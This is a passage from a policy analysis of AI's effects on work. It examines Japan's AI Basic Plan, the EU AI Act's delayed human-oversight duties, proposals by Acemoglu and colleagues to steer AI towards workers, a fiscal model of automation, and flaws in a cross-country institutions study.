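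Human agency is also central to the plan, which defines it as "the capacity to fulfill accountability for decisions". Its components include the ability to set goals, judgement and critical thinking, accountability, non-cognitive skills and a sense of self-worth. This definition treats agency as a personal quality, so schools and training can strengthen it. The government therefore proposes liberal arts education, offline learning and practical experience for young people.

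But the plan does not give employees any power to overrule an AI system or reject its advice. Without that power, a worker can have excellent judgement but no right to use it, and holding workers accountable for decisions they can't change only makes them easier to blame.

### Commitments to act and commitments to study

The plan's verbs matter, because on several of the hardest questions the government has promised only to look into them.

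| Subject | What the government undertakes | Action or study |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on jobs | Survey and analyse AI as both a substitute for workers and a complement to them, then take measures based on the results | Study first; measures unspecified |
| Reskilling | Support workers who learn AI skills, with help suited to their occupations | Action, without a target or budget |
| Liability, including for agentic AI | "Continuously examine" who is responsible when AI causes harm | Study |
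| The 2019 Human-Centered AI Society Principles | Examine what form they should take, and which judgements people should be responsible for | Study |
| Ways of working | Examine directions suited to the AI era | Study |
| AI agents in public administration | Develop rules for introducing them | Action, for public bodies only |
| People harmed by AI | Expand public advice services | Action |

Studying substitution and complementarity together is sensible, but the ministries will need to track entry-level hiring as well as redundancies and pay.

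The most specific idea about reskilling is the "Advanced Essential Worker", someone who uses digital technology in an essential job and so earns more than such jobs now pay. This could give the accounts clerk in Osaka a reason to retrain as a carer. But the government sets the price of care, so the higher pay would depend partly on its decisions.

The government accepts that agentic AI makes it less clear who is liable, but the plan has no rule for dividing liability among the developer, the employer and the person who set up the agent.

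The plan leaves these questions open even though its main ambition is for all organisations to review their decisions and operations "on the premise of AI", which the government calls AI transformation. The government has started by introducing an AI system called GENAI for 180,000 of its own officials, and it asks everyone to adopt a spirit of "trying first". Organisations can therefore bring in agents while ministries are still considering who is responsible for them. Employers may also stop training people to make judgements that the government later decides people should keep.

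Japan's government has reasons to hurry. The gap between Japan and faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025, and each year of delay harms villages without enough carers. Annual revisions let officials correct mistakes, but a ministry can withdraw a bad guideline much more easily than it can restore a skill that has disappeared from a workplace. The government also cites a projection that faster adoption of AI will add 0.2 percentage points to the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used), but it gives no comparable estimate for jobs.

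### Legal duties and political promises

Japan mostly encourages companies to manage AI risks voluntarily, while the European Union requires human oversight by law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

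This goes further than the Japanese plan because it gives the overseer authority as well as responsibility. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A firm could appoint a trained person with a stop button and still get the inattentive review that several experiments have found.

These duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June the European Parliament and EU ministers adopted an amendment to postpone them, and it took effect on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

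*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the content of the oversight duties is unchanged. Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August. A company in the EU must therefore tell a job applicant if the interviewer is a chatbot, but the Act does not yet require anyone to oversee the software that ranks the applications.

Opinions of the amendment depend on what people think was wrong with the Act. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, stresses that the rules still depend on the level of risk and that the main changes concern deadlines and supervisors' powers. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the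 EU more time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Act should take full effect in 2028, which leaves legislators time to change it again before every oversight duty applies.

In a speech on 30 November 2026, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

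Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement.

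| Text or statement | Subject | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Oversight of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring | Developers and users in the EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Japan's Second AI Basic Plan | People's responsibility for decisions | It directs ministries' work but places no oversight duty on companies |
| Burnham's proposed compact | Human control of AI, especially AI that improves itself | Nobody; other countries have yet to agree to it |
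| US and Chinese statements | Human control in general and in military decisions | Nobody |

Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions already applies, but only within its pilots. The statements by national leaders could still lead to treaties or laws, but they concern a different problem from the one most workers face. Burnham worried about AI that escapes human direction, and Bessent described military decisions. Even if both promises were fully kept, a delivery rider could still have no way to challenge the algorithm that sets the fare.

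### Nine ways to steer AI towards workers

Oversight rules deal with how people supervise existing AI. Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to influence the kinds of AI that companies build. They argue that markets supply too few tools that make workers' expertise more valuable, and they attribute this to the incentives of both the firms that buy AI and those that develop it.

Firms that buy automation can profit from it even when it wastes resources, because it can shift income from workers to owners. This can happen when workers earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because a profitable product depends on their knowledge. Economists call the extra pay a rent. In an invented example, a technician earns 120 but could produce and earn only 100 in another job, and a machine that does the same work costs 110. The firm saves 10 by installing the machine, but the technician loses 20,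 so together they are 10 worse off. Managers may also automate to weaken a union, or use AI surveillance to enforce effort they would otherwise have to reward.

Developers respond to what these buyers want, and their skills and business models then commit them to automation. Start-ups follow because they hope to sell their products to the dominant firms or be bought by them. Workers may add to the problem if they are reluctant to learn new tools. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology that treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can outperform people at every cognitive task, as the field's highest goal.

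Governments and economists propose nine policy directions. The table lists the problem each seems best suited to correct and whether it would require officials to predict how a tool will affect workers.

| Direction | Proposal | Problem | Prediction needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to encourage tools that support staff | Developers build what cost-cutting buyers want | Yes |
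| AI expertise in government | Create a federal advisory division | Officials know too little to set goals or buy well | Meant to improve predictions |
| Research grants | Fund work on AI that supports decisions and learning | Research concentrates on AGI and automation | Partly |
| Prize competitions | Set a goal and reward the best entries | Public money can protect weak projects | Partly |
| Tax | Tax hiring and training like equipment and software | The US tax code favours automation | No |
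| Competition | Examine mergers and stop predatory pricing | Dominant firms set the direction for start-ups | No |
| Worker voice | Give workers and unions a say, and limit unsafe or intrusive AI | Managers can use AI to take workers' rents | No |
| "Expertise theft" | Give people more control over the use of their work to train AI | Firms use expertise without paying for it | No |
| Licensing | Let less specialised staff do more with AI | Professions keep competitors out | No |

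Public purchasing is potentially the most powerful of these. US government insurance programmes paid for 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records. About 10% of American hospitals had them at the start, and almost all did within a decade. This shows that a government can spread a technology quickly, but not that it can predict how the technology will affect its users.

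The size of the problem is also uncertain. Acemoglu and colleagues call their view that firms neglect pro-worker AI an "informal assessment" and say that no authoritative estimates exist. They accept that such tools may simply be less profitable, or that firms may expect AGI to overtake them. In February 2026 they considered AGI distant, but by July the Japanese government was planning for agents that run entire operations, so a tool designed to assist an expert may now have less time to pay for itself.

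### Can governments pick the right tools?

Gans calls the nine directions a "laundry list" with no obvious connection to a bias against particular kinds of AI, which is too harsh on some of them. An employer who trains an AI on an expert's work gets a copy of the expertise and may pay nothing for the earnings the expert later loses. This resembles the unpriced pollution Gans uses as a model of market failure, although a contract could put a price on the loss. The rents argument also rests on a real difference between what benefits a firm and what benefits everyone. The tax proposal would also correct a distortion, but one that the government created.

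The objection is much stronger against looser licensing. Letting nurses do doctors' work levels expertise, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves consider the effect of such leveling on workers ambiguous. As Gans remarks, a doctor would not consider the policy pro-worker. Patients might benefit greatly, but that would not make it pro-worker.

AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, adds in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) that businesses close to a market can judge a technology better than planners can, though even those businesses are often surprised. Cash machines were expected to replace bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. A government that had protected tellers' old tasks might have kept them from taking on new ones. AEI instead proposes that governments invest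 in education and training, keep markets competitive and strengthen safety nets.

The examples suit the argument because they are all technologies that created jobs. AEI also expects higher productivity to raise wages eventually, though in economic models it does not necessarily do so.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology differs little, and that the difference is whether the designers want to support workers' autonomy or control them. They concede that they cannot forecast which use will prevail, or whether employers will turn the assistant into a tool for control.

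The best reply to Gans and AEI is that governments already steer AI. They tax wages and software at different rates, buy much of the technology used in hospitals and schools, and decide who may prescribe a drug. Keeping these policies unchanged would also favour some technologies over others. This argument supports policies that don't depend on a forecast, such as taxing wages and software equally and giving workers a say, more than attempts to pick winning products.

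When governments have to choose, they can test tools before buying them on a large scale. A school authority could randomly assign a teaching aid to some schools and then test what pupils know without it, as the trial at 19 universities did with students. It could also track how many teachers the schools hire and how those teachers spend their time. Such a trial would give the authority some evidence for its decision, though it would take time and might miss effects on pay across the profession.

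### Automation and public budgets

Government revenue depends partly on the balance between labour and capital income. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the budgets of the 27 EU countries as AI takes over more tasks, assuming tax rates stay the same. The EU as a whole taxes labour income at about 37% and capital income at about 20%.

In the main scenario, which is not a forecast, the share of tasks done by machines rises by 5 percentage points in the market sector and by 2.5 points in public services. Each newly automated task initially costs 20% less. The economy grows by 12%, but if public services grow in line with demand, the deficit before interest payments still rises by 0.87% of value added.

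Most of the rise comes from tax. Out of every €100 of value added, about €4.50 moves from employees to the owners of capital, and the government collects 17.4 cents less on each euro that moves, or about 80 cents in total. The other 9 cents or so comes from public services, which rely heavily on labour and so become relatively more expensive as wages rise. Tax revenue still grows, but more slowly than the economy.

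A government could avoid the larger deficit by holding public services at their present level. The deficit would then fall by 1.54% of value added and private consumption would grow by 17%, but schools, hospitals and care homes would provide no more than before. Services could instead grow by 7.3% without raising the deficit, though people would want 11.3%.

Automating public services faster makes the deficit slightly larger. If their share of automated tasks also rises by 5 points, the deficit increases by 0.92% instead of 0.87%. Services become cheaper, but the additional income goes to capital, which is taxed less, and people want more services as the economy grows. AI that makes teachers or doctors more productive reduces the deficit. Governments therefore have a budgetary reason to prefer augmentation in public services, however economists define "pro-worker".

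The deficit also depends on where the owners of capital live. If foreign investors finance all the new capital, and governments tax capital income only where its owners live, the deficit rises by 2.9% of value added, even if public services do not grow. Taxing the income where firms use the capital reduces the rise to 0.2%, or to 0.8% if services grow. A country that imports most of its AI would therefore need to consider where it taxes the profits.

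The model leaves out some factors that could make the outcome worse, including unemployment and the cost of helping people who lose their jobs. It also assumes that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If governments let them rise only with prices or wages, the saving would more than cover the increase in the deficit, but pensioners would fall behind everyone else, which is at odds with the aim of helping an ageing society. The study did not include Japan, and the tax effect would apply there only if Japan also taxes labour more heavily than capital.

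### Do institutions matter more than technology?

All of these proposals need governments that can collect taxes, enforce rules and buy technology competently. In *A Synergistic Model of Technological Capacity, Institutions, and Culture in the Transition*, Puzikov, Ponkratov and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much such abilities matter for reaching Society 5.0. They compared 102 countries using data centred on 2023. They wanted to explain countries' scores on an index of "human-centered outcomes", and they measured technology by an index of how ready governments are for AI and institutions mainly by the rule of law.

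Institutions were more strongly associated with outcomes than AI readiness was. After adjustment for income per head, population and economic conditions, a country one standard deviation higher on the rule of law scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on outcomes (95% interval 0.13 to 0.49), compared with 0.14 for AI readiness (0.00 to 0.28). The intervals overlap considerably, so the order could be due to chance. Income per head had the largest coefficient, at 0.38. The study also reports that AI readiness was more closely linked to outcomes in countries with better institutions.

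The result depends on the components of the outcome index, which the article does not list. Puzikov and colleagues say they put the indicators on a common scale and combined them to reflect inclusion, well-being, trust and social equity, "depending on final data availability and conceptual fit". A separate table of possible indicators includes the UN's Human Development Index, which contains national income per head, and its e-government index, which contains telecommunications and online services. If the outcome index includes them, the study is partly using income and technology to predict themselves. A public trust component could overlap with the rule of law in the same way. Puzikov and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for measuring well-being through digital infrastructure, so the missing list is a serious omission.

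The published numbers are also inconsistent. The correlation between outcomes and income per head is 0.92, so income alone accounts for about 85% of the variation between countries (0.92 squared). A model that includes income and four other variables must account for at least as much, but the reported figure is 69%. The same problem affects the rule of law, whose correlation of 0.89 implies 79%, while the model that contains it accounts for 58%. Both calculations use the same 102 countries, so at least one of the tables must be wrong.

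There are smaller errors too. The highest outcome score in the summary statistics is 1.82, but Finland's score in the list of countries is 2.15. Spain also appears in two groups of a ranking that should place it in only one. That ranking puts Finland, Denmark, Switzerland, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands closest to Society 5.0, and Japan in the second group.

Good institutions may well help a country benefit from AI, but a comparison at one point in time can't separate their effect from that of wealth, because richer countries can spend more on both courts and computers. A finance ministry should not use the results to choose between funding courts and funding computers until Puzikov and colleagues publish the components of their index and correct the tables.
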